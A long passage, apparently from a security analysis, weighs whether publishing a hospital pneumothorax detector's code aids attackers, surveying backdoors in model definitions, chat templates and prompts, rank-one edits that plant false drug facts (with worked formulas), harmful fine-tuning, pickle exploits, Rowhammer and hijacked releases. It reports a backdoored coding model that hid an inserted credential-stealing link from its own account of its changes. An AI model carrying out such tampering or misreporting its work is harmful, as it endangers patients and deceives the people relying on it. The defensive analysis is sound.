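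These figures are for a victim who uses the attacker's finished model unchanged, so they don't show whether the backdoor survives retraining. The researchers trained 50 models for each attack and reported the best one, as an attacker could. An older attack that plants the backdoor by adding mislabelled images to the training data did about as well, with 81.2% on ordinary images and 10.1% with the trigger.

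The attacks differed in how well they survived when the victim trained the model further. In one test, the attacker supplied a model for German traffic signs, and the victim fine-tuned it on a smaller set of Belgian signs. The backdoor from mislabelled images gradually faded, and a backdoor made by editing the weights directly vanished after one pass through the new data. The backdoor in the model definition persisted.

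In the hardest test, the victim took a network that the attacker had trained on CIFAR-10, reset every weight to a random value and trained it from scratch to recognise 12 celebrities. Over 50 repetitions, the backdoors in the weights had no effect, as expected. The altered definition still cut accuracy about eightfold when the trigger was present, to the level of guessing, and modestly lowered accuracy when it was absent. In the examples shown, the network identified every marked face as Will Smith.

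The design's serious weakness was that Bober-Irizar and colleagues could make the network fail but couldn't choose which wrong answer it gave, because the effect of the large added value depends on weights that the victim has yet to learn. In a pneumothorax detector, the trigger might push every score towards 0 and hide collapsed lungs, or towards 1 and flag healthy patients. False alarms waste time, but they get the X-ray to a radiologist sooner.

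Chest X-rays might also interfere with this trigger. They usually carry a bright metal letter that marks the patient's left or right side, often against a dark background. A detector that looks for very bright pixels next to very dark ones could fire on many ordinary X-rays, and training could then teach the network to ignore the detector. The chest X-ray library described earlier also shrinks every image to 224 by 224 pixels, which could erase the trigger. If the original is 2,240 pixels wide, each pixel the network receives blends about 100 original pixels, so a three-pixel checkerboard would blur into grey. The attacker would have to use a larger mark, which people are more likely to see, or get access to the image after the hospital's software has shrunk it.

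### Stronger designs since 2022

Four of the same researchers removed most of these weaknesses in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024). According to the paper, the original backdoor fired only some of the time, training could disable it, and it offered no general way to pick a different trigger. The researchers built new detectors from logic gates, the yes-or-no operations that underlie all digital computing, and made the gates from arithmetic that neural networks already contain. In principle, such gates can detect any exact pattern.

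They also show how an altered network can override its own answer. If f(x) is the network's normal output and d(x) is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, the altered network returns

f(x) × (1 − d(x))

An attacker could get the failure they want by applying this change to the final score of the X-ray model. An unmarked X-ray that scores 0.93 would keep that score, but the same X-ray with the mark would score 0. Retraining the model would not help the hospital, because the marked X-ray scores 0 whatever the weights are.

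Langford and colleagues describe 12 types of backdoor in the model definition. On CIFAR-10, all 12 worked every time the trigger was present, and none reduced ordinary accuracy. In minimal form, half needed nine or fewer extra lines of code. When the researchers trained an altered network and an untouched one from the same random starting point, the two sets of weights were bit-for-bit identical.

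That last result matters to a hospital that checks only its weights file, because the file from an altered program can exactly match the file from a clean one. Someone can also load clean weights into an altered model definition. Langford and colleagues did this with a network that had 92.96% accuracy, and with a precise detector the accuracy didn't change. A hospital could therefore download the university's genuine weights, combine them with a definition file from somebody else's fork, and have a backdoored model without training anything.

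The new designs are probably less suited to natural triggers such as pacemakers. Fixed logic can match an exact arrangement of pixels, but a pacemaker's position and angle vary from one X-ray to the next, so recognising one would probably take learned weights. Langford and colleagues used the checkerboard in their experiments. On present evidence, an attacker would do better with code poisoning if they wanted a pacemaker as the trigger, or with an altered definition if they could put an exact mark on the image.

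*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute in Britain, reviews the research that followed. It describes several other points at which someone can insert the extra path, including the compiler or export tool, which converts a finished model into the form it will run in, and programs that design networks automatically. An attack through the compiler does not alter the model's source code, so publishing or withholding that code has little effect on this risk.

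The survey is less clear about whether such backdoors exist outside laboratories. Childress and colleagues report that a commercial scanner examined 4.47 million versions of models on the public website Hugging Face and raised about 352,000 warnings across 51,700 models. Only some of those warnings concern the structure of the network. The survey calls the scanner's findings the first confirmed examples in the wild in one passage, but elsewhere calls them suspicious and unconfirmed, because no public analysis had shown that anyone could trigger the hidden branches. The more cautious description seems right, since an unusual branch may have an innocent explanation.

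*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) describes a more damaging use of the extra path. Servers often process several users' requests together, in a batch, to save time. The researchers altered the structure of language models so that a trigger in the attacker's request could copy another user's output to the attacker or replace it with something else. They think the method would also apply to image models. If it did, a marked X-ray could change the score of a different patient whose image was in the same batch, even though that patient's own X-ray had no mark. The attacker would still have to get an image into the hospital's queue at the right moment.

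Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, extended the idea to models that take both pictures and text. They altered two such models so that a chosen word in the question shifts the network's internal values in a fixed direction. In one experiment, the word "image" triggered a shift towards refusing to answer. The altered models refused 98.7% to 100% of the questions that contained the word, and their accuracy on ordinary questions didn't change. In another experiment, the word "car" was meant to make the model identify other makes of car as BMWs. People asking about a car will often use that word without any prompting from an attacker.

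A hospital that uses this kind of model to draft radiology reports might face a similar attack, with a common clinical word as the trigger. But Briglia and colleagues kept the models' existing weights, so they didn't test whether the backdoor would still steer a model towards a chosen answer after someone retrained it from scratch. The direction they add was calculated for one set of weights and would probably have a different meaning with new ones.

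### What researchers have tried on medical models

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which a poisoned loss calculation or an altered model definition made a medical model miss disease. The evidence that such changes can make a model err comes from experiments on images of cats, celebrities and traffic signs, and on film reviews.

Backdoors work on medical models. *StealthMark* (2026), which proposes using a harmless backdoor to prove who owns a model, lists earlier attacks on chest X-ray classifiers and on models that combine medical images with text. It also cites work that found models that outline organs or tumours highly vulnerable. In the attacks it describes, the attacker introduces the trigger during training. A poisoned loss calculation does the same, but in memory instead of in the image folder, so chest X-ray models can probably learn a backdoor that way too.

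In the experiments that come closest to medicine, altered code steals data. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) altered the model code that comes with a language model's weights in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*. When the victim fine-tunes the model on private text, the altered code finds data such as passwords and identity numbers and adds a hidden loss that makes the model memorise them. The attacker later retrieves them by asking the finished model the right questions.

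In one of their tests, the researchers planted artificial secrets in 12,000 medical questions and answers, and they recovered every secret. The model scored 0.162 on its ordinary task, compared with 0.166 after fine-tuning with unaltered code. The experiment combines both kinds of tampering, since the change is in the model's own code and acts through the loss. It also confirms that a model trained with altered code can learn a hidden second task on medical text without much loss of quality. It doesn't show that the same approach would produce a wrong diagnosis.

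A model that returns a single score can also leak information, though less. In *A Method to Facilitate Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Learning Models*, Chen and Pattabiraman (2024) altered the loss calculation and the network's structure so that the trained model reveals whose records were in the training data. On average, the attacker could identify more than 99% of the training examples while misidentifying 0.1% of other examples as training data, and the model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. They cite clinical records as an example of sensitive data. For the hospital's pneumothorax detector, the leak would reveal that a particular person had been X-rayed there.

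A trained model can also leak whole images. *Data Stealing Attack on Medical Images* (2022) considers outside data scientists who are allowed to train a network inside a hospital's protected data store but to take out only the network. An attacker can use the exported network to regenerate training images outside the store at high visual quality.

### What the attacker still needs

All of these attacks depend on someone running the altered code. Code poisoning works only if whoever trains the model runs it. A hospital that installs the university's finished weights never runs the training code, so an altered copy can affect it only if the university used one. Deleting the altered file after training doesn't help, because the backdoor is already in the weights. An altered model definition, by contrast, has to be present every time the model scores an X-ray. It threatens even hospitals that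 never train anything, but restoring the original definition file removes the backdoor, and with the most precise designs the weights remain usable.

People do run code they haven't read. Chen and Pattabiraman cite a survey in which, on average, more than 64% of participants admitted to using outside code without inspecting it. Li and colleagues found that nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face require users to run code supplied by the model's provider. These figures describe machine-learning users in general. A hospital's approval process might be much stricter, or its staff might have less experience with this kind of software than the survey's participants.

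Publishing the code helps an attacker prepare an altered version. A copy of the university's real code with a few lines changed will train a model properly and look familiar to anyone who knows the project. But the attacker could instead alter a large shared library that the project uses. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that these libraries have their own loss calculations and take frequent contributions from dozens of people. A change to a library would reach the projects that use it as easily if their own code were secret as if it were public.

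The attacker also faces considerable uncertainty. A blind attacker can practice on public X-rays, but can't check whether the hospital's model learned the backdoor or whether the hospital's image-preparation code blurs the trigger. An artificial trigger requires access to the scanner, the image archive or the patient. With a natural trigger, the attacker may never learn whether a patient with both the chosen pacemaker and a collapsed lung came to the hospital.

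## Altering a finished model

An attacker who alters a finished model can test it on thousands of public X-rays before anyone else downloads it, whereas one who poisons training code has to release it without knowing whether the backdoor will work on someone else's data. The attacker can change a finished model in several places, and the easiest is the ordinary code around the network.

### One line in the alert code

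Suppose the university's pneumothorax detector raises an alert whenever an X-ray scores above 0.5 (the figures in this example are invented). In a test on 100 X-rays of collapsed lungs, 92 score above 0.5 and 61 score above 0.9. If someone changes one line of the alert code to raise the threshold to 0.9, the program misses 39 collapsed lungs instead of 8, even though the weights and scores are unchanged.

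The 31 are probably the less obvious cases, which a tired radiologist might also overlook. The program still catches the obvious ones and raises fewer false alarms, which the staff might welcome. If 90 of 1,000 healthy X-rays score above 0.5 and only 10 score above 0.9, false alarms fall from 90 to 10.

A higher threshold affects every patient, but an attacker could also make the code around the model fail only for some. The file that a scanner sends usually contains the patient's age, sex and identity number as well as the image. A second line of code could raise the threshold only for patients over 80, or for one particular person. This backdoor would require no machine learning and no mark on the X-ray, but anyone who read the code could see the condition.

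Publishing the alert code makes this edit trivial, but withholding it would achieve little if the weights and model definition were public, because an attacker could write a replacement in a few lines.

### Chat templates

A hospital that wants to summarise patient notes without sending them to an outside company can download a language model and run it on its own computers. Each time someone sends a message, a small program called the chat template assembles the model's input into one string of text, adding markers that separate the operator's standing instructions from the user's question. GGUF, a popular file format for these models, stores the template and the weights in a single file, so anyone who downloads the weights also downloads this program.

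Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, turned a model's chat template into a backdoor by adding fewer than ten lines to it, without changing the model's weights. The new lines check the user's message for a certain phrase. If the phrase is present, they insert a hidden instruction at the start of the text, where models tend to give it the most authority. If the phrase is absent, the altered template produces exactly the same text as the original.

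The researchers tested eighteen models from seven families, with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. The trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction asked for plausible but incorrect answers. Each model answered 500 factual questions under four conditions, with the original or altered template and with or without the phrase. Average accuracy was 89.6% with the original template and no phrase, and 14.8% with the altered template and the phrase. In the other two conditions, accuracy changed by an average of 1.7 percentage points.

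Results for the GPT-OSS family of models changed by 6 points in those conditions. When the phrase is absent, the altered template can't be the cause, because the model receives the same text with either template. The phrase itself may have changed some answers, or the difference may come from randomness in how these models generate text.

Many of the wrong answers would be hard to spot. For example, when asked what career Nikola Tesla's father had planned for his son, a model with the original template correctly answered the priesthood. With the altered template and the trigger, it answered medical doctor.

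These were general-knowledge questions, but hidden instructions also work on medical ones. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) added malicious sentences to the prompts that accompany patient notes, as the maker of a dishonest medical app could. GPT-4o, a closed model from OpenAI, recommended a Covid-19 vaccine for 88% of about 200 hospital patients without the hidden sentence and for 6% with it. The share of patients for whom it suggested taking ibuprofen with warfarin, which can cause serious bleeding, rose from 1% to 61%. Yang and colleagues didn't use a chat template, but one could deliver the same sentences.

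*BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a second template study, covered six open and three closed models. The hidden instruction made them put any text containing the trigger into the wrong category, with success rates of up to 100%. Closed models therefore follow hidden instructions too, but their vendors normally control the template, while anyone can edit an open model's file and upload it again.

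An altered language model can also tamper with other software. Fogel and colleagues put a backdoored template into a model that writes computer code. When a developer asked it to make a web application "production ready", it did the work but also inserted a link to the attacker's script, which stole login details from people who opened the application. The model's explanation of its changes left out the link. A hospital programmer who used such an assistant could put malicious code into the hospital's systems without installing an altered medical model.

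### Files that run code when someone opens them

A weights file should contain only numbers, but many also contain instructions. Researchers write most of these models in Python, which has a convenient file format called pickle. A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding whatever the user saved, and Python carries them out as it opens the file. Because these instructions can include commands unrelated to the model, an attacker can hide a command in an otherwise genuine weights file. The command will run on the hospital's computer when the file is opened, before the model analyses any X-rays.

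Developers have had to fix this problem repeatedly in MONAI, a widely used open-source toolkit for medical imaging. The first flaws were reported in 2025 and affected versions up to 1.5.0. NVD's *CVE-2025-58757* (2025), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, describes a function that automatically unpickled certain data without a safety check. OSV's *MONAI's unsafe torch usage may lead to arbitrary code execution* covers a flaw in how the toolkit loaded saved models. PyTorch, the library MONAI is built on, has a safe setting that restricts what a file can do as it loads. MONAI used this setting in one place but not everywhere, so a model downloaded to save training time could run hidden code. MONAI's *What’s new in 1.5.1* lists fixes for both flaws and a third.

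NVD's *CVE-2026-21851* describes another flaw in the MONAI toolkit. Downloaded archives could write files outside their intended folder and so might overwrite parts of other programs. The toolkit's other download functions already had a check against this. MONAI's *What's new in 1.5.2* lists a single security fix in that version, which came out in January 2026.

In April, GitLab's *GHSA-89gg-p5r5-q6r4* (2026) listed another function that unpickled files without checking them. The original notice wrongly gave 1.5.2 as the version that fixed it. A follow-up notice, which the security company Kodem reproduces in *GHSA-QXQ5-QHX6-94QW*, reported that nobody had edited the relevant file since July 2024, eighteen months before 1.5.2 came out. A hospital that had upgraded to 1.5.2 would have believed it was safe. According to MONAI's *What’s new in 1.6.0*, the developers then replaced pickle in that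 function with JSON, a text format that stores data but not commands.

Image files, like model files, can carry malicious commands. Kodem's *GHSA-wg9g-w2j2-8pgr* describes a flaw in the part of MONAI that reads images stored as NumPy arrays, a common format in research. The reader always allowed pickle, so an attacker could hide a command in what looked like a scan. MONAI 1.6.0 disables pickle by default.

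Commands hidden in a malicious file run with the permissions the hospital gave the program, which may let the attacker change the deployed copy of the model. The notices describe what such a file could do but don't report a case at a hospital.

MONAI's record shows both a benefit and a risk of openness. Someone noticed the missing repair by looking at the file's public history, which would have been impossible with closed code. But attackers can also use the same notices to learn where to look, and many hospitals install fixes slowly. Keeping its own code secret would not protect a university from these flaws, because they are in a toolkit that is already public.

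### Writing a false fact into the weights

A program that blocks hidden commands will still load any set of weights, and altered weights can also do harm. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, inserted false medical facts into language models by changing 1.1% of the weights. In a model with 6 billion weights, that is about 66 million, all in one layer.

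The method relies on how these models seem to store facts. Part of each layer works like a lookup table. It converts the text so far into a list of numbers called a key, k, and multiplies the key by a grid of weights, W, to get another list called a value, v. For text about insulin, the value helps the model continue with "hyperglycemia" (high blood sugar), which insulin treats. An attacker might want the model to continue with "hypoglycemia" (low blood sugar) instead. Insulin lowers blood sugar further, so a patient who received it for hypoglycemia could die.

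The attacker first looks for a value that produces the wrong word. They run the model on an unfinished sentence about what insulin treats, and adjust the value a little at a time until "hypoglycemia" becomes the likely next word. Call the result v′. The attacker then changes the grid so that the insulin key produces v′:

W′ = W + (v′ − Wk) × (C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The first bracket is the correction, the difference between the value the attacker wants and the value the model currently produces. The rest of the formula applies that correction in proportion to how closely a key resembles the insulin key. C describes how keys usually vary, which helps the edit avoid disturbing common keys. Mathematicians call this a rank-one change because the whole adjustment is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row.

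In a toy version with two numbers in each list and without C, let the rows of W be (3, 1) and (0, 2). The insulin key is (1, 0), so its value is (3, 0). The aspirin key is (0, 1), so its value is (1, 2). The attacker wants insulin to give (0, 3), so the correction is (−3, 3), and the formula adds it to the first column of W. The rows become (0, 1) and (3, 2). Insulin now gives (0, 3), while aspirin, whose key is unrelated to insulin's, still gives (1, 2). The edit can spill over to related drugs. A drug with the key (0.2, 1), which partly resembles insulin's, moves by a fifth of the correction, from (1.6, 2) to (1, 2.6).

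Han and colleagues tried the method on 1,025 biomedical facts, using four models with 6 to 8 billion weights. The correct completion became less likely and the false one much more likely, even when they reworded the question. One model that had learned a false use for nitroprusside, a drug for high blood pressure, also described it as a diabetes treatment in several other contexts. The models' ability to predict ordinary text didn't change, so a general test of quality would not have revealed the edit.

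In a separate test, the researchers wrote 1,048 false statements based on questions from the US medical licensing exam and used them to alter Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta. The altered model answered 36.0% of the questions differently from the original. These changes may not all be new errors. A model of this size already gets some questions wrong, so some changes may have replaced one wrong answer with another.

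They also argue that an edit would carry over if a hospital later fine-tuned the model for its own use. Their test of persistence doesn't show this. They asked an altered model unrelated questions and then returned to the false fact in the same conversation, during which the weights would not have changed anyway. The edit also has no trigger, so everyone who asks about insulin gets the false answer, and a pharmacist could come across it by accident.

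This attack needs the weights and the code that runs them. The training code and the training data would add very little.

### Fine-tuning on bad advice

Fine-tuning is a less precise way to change a finished model, but it needs less expertise. The attacker only has to collect examples of the behaviour they want and train the model on them. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models on 1,000 summaries of real hospital notes, each paired with either a normal answer or a harmful one, and tested them on about 200 other summaries. The table shows how often two of the models made each recommendation.

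| Recommendation | GPT-4o, normal answers | GPT-4o, harmful answers | Llama-3.3 70B, normal answers | Llama-3.3 70B, harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% | 100% | 12.9% |
| Ibuprofen with warfarin | 0.5% | 60.2% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| CT scan | 75.0% | 92.0% | 73.6% | 97.0% |
| MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% | 46.8% | 98.0% |

Fine-tuning on harmful advice hardly changed scores on standard medical exams. On one of them, GPT-4o scored 81.9% after fine-tuning on normal vaccine advice and 78.9% after fine-tuning on harmful vaccine advice. For the drug pair, the scores were 80.8% and 80.2%.

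If a hospital has no record of what its model used to recommend, a low rate of vaccine recommendations is weak evidence that someone has altered the model. Even the unaltered models differed widely, with GPT-4 recommending the vaccine for every patient and Llama-2 70B for only 8%.

The attack doesn't depend on published weights, since it also worked on GPT-4o, a closed model. Yang and colleagues used a fine-tuning service that lets customers train a version of the model without receiving its weights. An attacker could build a harmful app on such a version, but the vendor would still be hosting it and could shut it down. With Llama, the attacker can upload the altered weights under any name, and nobody can recall the copies.

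### Backdoors in chest X-ray models

Hospitals can adapt some medical image models without retraining them. These models compare an image with a short text for each possible diagnosis and choose the closest match. To adapt one, a developer keeps its weights fixed and trains a prompt, a small set of numbers placed in front of each text. Training the prompt takes only a few dozen labelled images per diagnosis, and the resulting file is tiny and easy to share.

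In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026) hid backdoors in such prompts. They trained the prompt and the trigger together, using 32 images per diagnosis. The trigger combined a small patch in the bottom left corner with faint noise across the whole image, which changed each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255. They tested four models on collections of chest X-rays and tissue slides, in twelve combinations.

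In ten of the twelve, at least 95% of images with the trigger received the attacker's chosen diagnosis. MedCLIP, a chest X-ray model, gave that diagnosis for 99.6% of the images with the trigger from a Covid-19 collection, while its accuracy on ordinary images was 81.3%, compared with 82.2% for a clean prompt. But on another collection, its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 58.5% to 47.2%, which a careful hospital ought to notice.

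This experiment is much closer to the case of the pneumothorax detector than those on cats and traffic signs. But the researchers used each diagnosis in turn as the target and averaged the scores, so the result doesn't measure missed disease. The attacker also has to add the noise and the patch to the patient's image.

A backdoored prompt sometimes works on a model it wasn't made for. Prompts made for MedCLIP worked almost as well on a second X-ray model, but prompts made for the second model worked much less well on MedCLIP. A hospital may therefore be at risk even if it runs a different model from the one the attacker used.

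Khan and colleagues also tried to repair infected prompts. Their method uses a small set of clean images to train a new prompt that differs from the infected one. For MedCLIP on the Covid-19 images, this reduced the trigger's success rate from 99.6% to 5.1%. For the second X-ray model on the same images, 54.4% of the attacks still succeeded.

The attacker needs the full image model to train a malicious prompt, so this attack requires published weights. The university's source code would at most save the attacker some time.

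### Poisoned training data

Unlike all the changes described so far, poisoning the training data doesn't require the attacker to edit a file that belongs to the model. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, by Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, describes an insider, such as a radiology technician, who can add records in the course of normal work but has no access to the model's code or to the computers that train it. The technician adds misleading images to the hospital's collection, and the hospital's own unaltered code trains a faulty model on them.

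Abtahi and colleagues conclude from 41 earlier security studies that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can be enough to poison a model, that attacks typically succeed at least 60% of the time, and that the number of poisoned samples matters more than their share of the data. In their hypothetical opening example, 250 poisoned images in a collection of a million (0.025%) teach a radiology model to miss early lung cancers in some groups of patients. The eight hospital scenarios they work through are also hypothetical.

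The findings on fine-tuning may be compatible, at least for small collections, although they seem to disagree. Yang and colleagues report that their attacks needed a large share of harmful answers. For CT scans and X-rays, the effect kept growing until about 75% of the samples were harmful. But they had only 1,000 training notes, so half of them would be 500, the top of the range that Abtahi and colleagues give.

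This threat is serious, but it has little bearing on whether a developer should publish the code. The technician can poison the data whether or not the code is public, and the harm is about the same in both cases.

### Repackaged phone apps

Keeping source code secret also gives limited protection once a vendor ships a model to its users. In *DeepPayload*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2021) took compiled models out of Android apps and added backdoors without the source code or the training data. They converted each model back into a diagram of its calculations, inserted an extra branch and recompiled it. The branch contains a small network trained to detect a trigger in the input, and a switch that replaces the model's normal output when the trigger appears.

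The triggers were real objects and signs in front of the camera. The backdoor had a success rate of 93.5% on photographs from 30 volunteers. It reduced the accuracy of five common image models by at most 1.4 percentage points and added less than two milliseconds to each prediction. Of 116 apps from Google's app store that contained such models, 54 were vulnerable, including some medical apps.

A trained trigger detector might recognise a pacemaker, unlike a backdoor made from fixed logic. An attacker could train a small network to do this on public X-rays and attach it to a finished pneumothorax detector. Li and colleagues worked with photographs, so their results don't show how well this would work on X-rays. Attaching a trained network looks easier than using poisoned training code to teach a model the same trigger.

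*MalModel* (2024) describes a related attack that hides malicious software among a model's weights and releases it when the trigger appears. The attack succeeded on 24 of 58 apps.

Publishing the source code would add little to either attack, because everyone who installs the app already has the model. The code might save the attacker some work in figuring out what the model's inputs and outputs mean. The harder part is getting patients or doctors to install the altered app instead of the real one, and keeping the code secret does not make that any harder.

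### Flipping bits in memory

An attacker can even alter a model without changing any file. While a model runs, its weights sit in the computer's memory, which stores each 0 or 1 as an electric charge. If a program rapidly and repeatedly reads certain rows of memory, charge can leak from the rows next to them and flip some bits. Security researchers call this Rowhammer.

Flipping a single bit in one of a model's weights can ruin the model. Computers commonly store a weight as 32 bits, some of which set the scale of the number. Flipping the most significant of those turns a weight of 0.5 into about 170 trillion trillion trillion. *GPUHammer* (2025) cites earlier simulations in which one such flip reduced a model's accuracy by up to 99%, and almost half of the weights were vulnerable. It then demonstrates the attack on a real graphics card. A detector damaged this way would be useless to everyone,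 so the hospital would soon notice.

Wang, Roy and Fei (2026), in *BridgeHammer*, caused selective failure in three image models on an Intel desktop computer whose processor and built-in graphics chip share memory. Averaged over six set-ups, the altered models gave the attacker's answer on 88.9% of images with the trigger and were right on 86.3% of ordinary images.

The attack takes considerable preparation. Each memory module has its own weak spots, and hammering can flip bits that the attacker did not choose. *ROBBIN* (2026) points out that earlier designs ignored these extra flips, which made their backdoors unpredictable. The attacker therefore has to map the target computer's memory and design the backdoor around its faults. In *BridgeHammer*, the attacker also has to run a program on that computer and pause the model's program twice, first to move the chosen weights to the weak spots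 and then to flip the bits.

An intruder who can pause a program on a hospital's computer and flip bits in the model may have easier options. On most systems, pausing a program requires access to the user account that runs it or administrator rights, and either might be enough to edit the alert threshold directly. Flipping bits in memory has the advantage of leaving the weights file on the disk unchanged, so checking that file would not reveal the tampering. Reloading the model from the disk would presumably remove the backdoor.

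Published weights let the attacker work out in advance which bits to flip. Published source code helps less, because the attacker has to know when the model loads, and that depends mostly on a public Intel library. The method also assumes that the attacker can already read the weights file on the target machine, so a hospital that kept its weights secret would only delay the calculation until after the break-in.

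## How an altered copy could reach a clinic

An attacker who has built a pneumothorax detector that misses the patients they want it to miss still has to get a hospital to run it. They can try to fool whoever chooses the hospital's software, or take over a source that the hospital already trusts. Someone who works for the hospital or its supplier may not need to do either. Publishing the code helps an attacker fool people, but it is much less useful for stealing a password to take over a trusted source.

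### A look-alike on a model-sharing site

Anyone with a free account can upload a model to Hugging Face. The attacker could copy the university's repository, replace the weights and upload the result under a name one letter away from the original. The company Mithril Security demonstrated something similar in 2023. It edited the weights of GPT-J, an open language model from the research group EleutherAI, so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. It then uploaded the altered model under the name "EleuterAI", without the h.

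Publication makes this route easier, because the attacker gets the real code and instructions to copy. If the university had published nothing, the attacker could still invent a research group and upload their own detector, but a hospital would have little reason to choose it. Even with publication, the attack works only if hospital staff find the altered copy instead of following the link in the university's paper to the original.

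The largest count of suspicious uploads comes from the security company Protect AI, whose scanner Childress and colleagues discuss. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* (2025) reports that by 1 April 2025 the scanner had checked 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and flagged 51,700 models. If each flagged model has its own repository, about one repository in 27 contains a flagged model.

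Most of those models may well be harmless. The scanner flags any file that can run code on the user's machine, whatever the code's purpose, which is reasonable because attackers can disguise harmful code. The total therefore counts files that could do damage, and nobody knows how many were meant to. Some of the warnings concern backdoors in a model's structure, but nobody had publicly shown that any of those backdoors worked, and the one file that Childress and colleagues name, SoccerTwos, plays a simulated football game.

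Another security company, JFrog, ran a smaller scan for known attacks. It flagged about 100 models, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, and about a fifth of them opened a connection that could let an outsider control the user's computer. Other security researchers may have uploaded some of these as tests. JFrog also cites a harmless test model that was labeled "Unsafe" on the site.

These scans show that dangerous files get onto the site where a hospital might look for a model. They provide little evidence about altered diagnoses, because a scanner that searches for hidden commands would not flag a detector trained to miss collapsed lungs in patients with a certain pacemaker.

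### A hijacked maintainer account

An attacker who has the password or access token of someone who can publish releases can post the altered copy at the genuine address instead of under a misspelled name, so even a careful hospital will download it.

LiteLLM is a widely used program that passes requests to language models from many companies. In March 2026, somebody uploaded two malicious versions of it to PyPI, the main public index of Python software, probably through a maintainer's stolen account. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the theft to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developer used to check its own software. The developer says the malicious versions were online for about 40 minutes, but the times in NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* (2026) imply three hours.

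The attacker did not alter LiteLLM's public source code, and people who installed the program from its GitHub repository were safe. After the attack, LiteLLM checked its earlier releases by comparing each one with the code it was supposed to contain. Because the source code is public, any outsider could repeat that comparison, whereas only the vendor could do so for a closed product.

Publishing code may help a hijacker slightly, since a public repository usually shows who maintains the project and how they build each release, but the hijacker still has to get the password.

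PyPI's staff advise developers to refuse contributions of files that people can't read, because an attacker used such a file to hide a backdoor in xz-utils, a common compression tool. But a model project needs its weights, which people can't read either.

### A compromised library

The university's detector relies on outside libraries such as PyTorch, and malicious code in any of them would run inside the detector. Attackers have compromised at least six packages or releases of AI software since late 2024. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) covers an attack on Ultralytics, a library for finding objects in images. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026) reproduces a notice from the makers of PyTorch Lightning, which many researchers use to train networks. LiteLLM (2026) describes a second attack on its own software and one on the French AI company Mistral. The Hacker News' *Attackers Compromise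 Microsoft's Agent Framework PyPI Package to Steal Cloud Credentials* (2026) covers the latest attack.

| Date | Package | What the attackers did | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Ultralytics | Inserted code while the project's system was building a release, then used an old access token to publish more | PyPI |
| March 2026 | LiteLLM | Uploaded two versions that stole passwords and keys | LiteLLM |
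| April 2026 | PyTorch Lightning | Released two versions that appeared to steal login details | OSV |
| May 2026 | Mistral AI's Python package | Released a malicious version, along with those of over 170 JavaScript packages | LiteLLM |
| October 2026 | LiteLLM | Made the official release system publish a version that stole login details and opened the computer to remote commands | LiteLLM |
| November 2026 | Microsoft Agent Framework | Released two versions that stole login details for cloud services | The Hacker News |

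So this route works, even against large companies. The attackers mostly wanted login details, and nobody is known to have used one of these releases to change a medical model's answers, though the attackers probably could have. According to an analysis summarised in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)* (Neely, 2026), the October version of LiteLLM ran its malicious code in any Python program on the same computer, including programs that didn't use LiteLLM. A hospital that had installed that version to summarise patient notes would also have exposed a pneumothorax detector on the same machine.

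As with the flaws in MONAI, withholding the university's own code would do almost nothing about this, and closed products use many of the same libraries.

### A corrupted update

Attackers can also use a project's own release system to publish a malicious version. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the attacker got in through a master key that nobody had cancelled and used it to steal access tokens for GitHub, as The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) explains. They then pointed the release system at a look-alike of LiteLLM's repository. The system built, signed and published the malicious version itself, so the signature was genuine.

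Public code probably made the look-alike easier to prepare, but the look-alike would have been useless without the stolen tokens. Customers who used LiteLLM's private enterprise release were not affected, perhaps because they received it through a different channel.

Whether a hospital receives a corrupted update depends heavily on when and how often it fetches updates. If a malicious version is online for three hours and a hospital fetches the newest version at one random moment in a 30-day month, its chance of getting the malicious version is 3 in 720, or about 0.4%. For a hospital that fetches the newest version every night, the chance is 3 in 24, or 12.5%.

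Closed products can also be altered through updates. In January 2025, two US agencies warned hospitals about the Contec CMS8000, a Chinese-made bedside monitor that displays vital signs such as heart rate and blood oxygen. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, found a hidden function in the monitor's software that could connect to a fixed internet address, copy files from it and overwrite the monitor's own. Unlike a normal update system, it didn't check what the files were or keep track of versions. Anyone who controlled the address could have changed how the monitor worked. The monitor also sent patient details to the address, which belonged to a university with no apparent part in the patients' care.

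CISA called the function a backdoor, but the security company Claroty studied the same monitor and thought poor design more likely. Claroty's explanation of the manufacturer's intent seems more plausible, because the product's manual includes the address, with instructions for hospitals to assign it to a computer on their own network. A manufacturer trying to hide a backdoor would be unlikely to publish its address. The intent makes little difference to a hospital, since an outsider could have exploited the function either way. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, said at the time that it knew of no injuries or deaths connected with the flaw.

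Contec had not published the monitor's source code. That secrecy didn't prevent the flaw, and it may have helped the function go unnoticed for years.

### An insider at the hospital

Some hospital staff can change the deployed copy without deceiving anyone. An administrator who maintains the detector's server could raise its alert threshold or replace its weights in a few minutes. The administrator could find out which setting to change by reading the public code, but often could also find it in the installed files.

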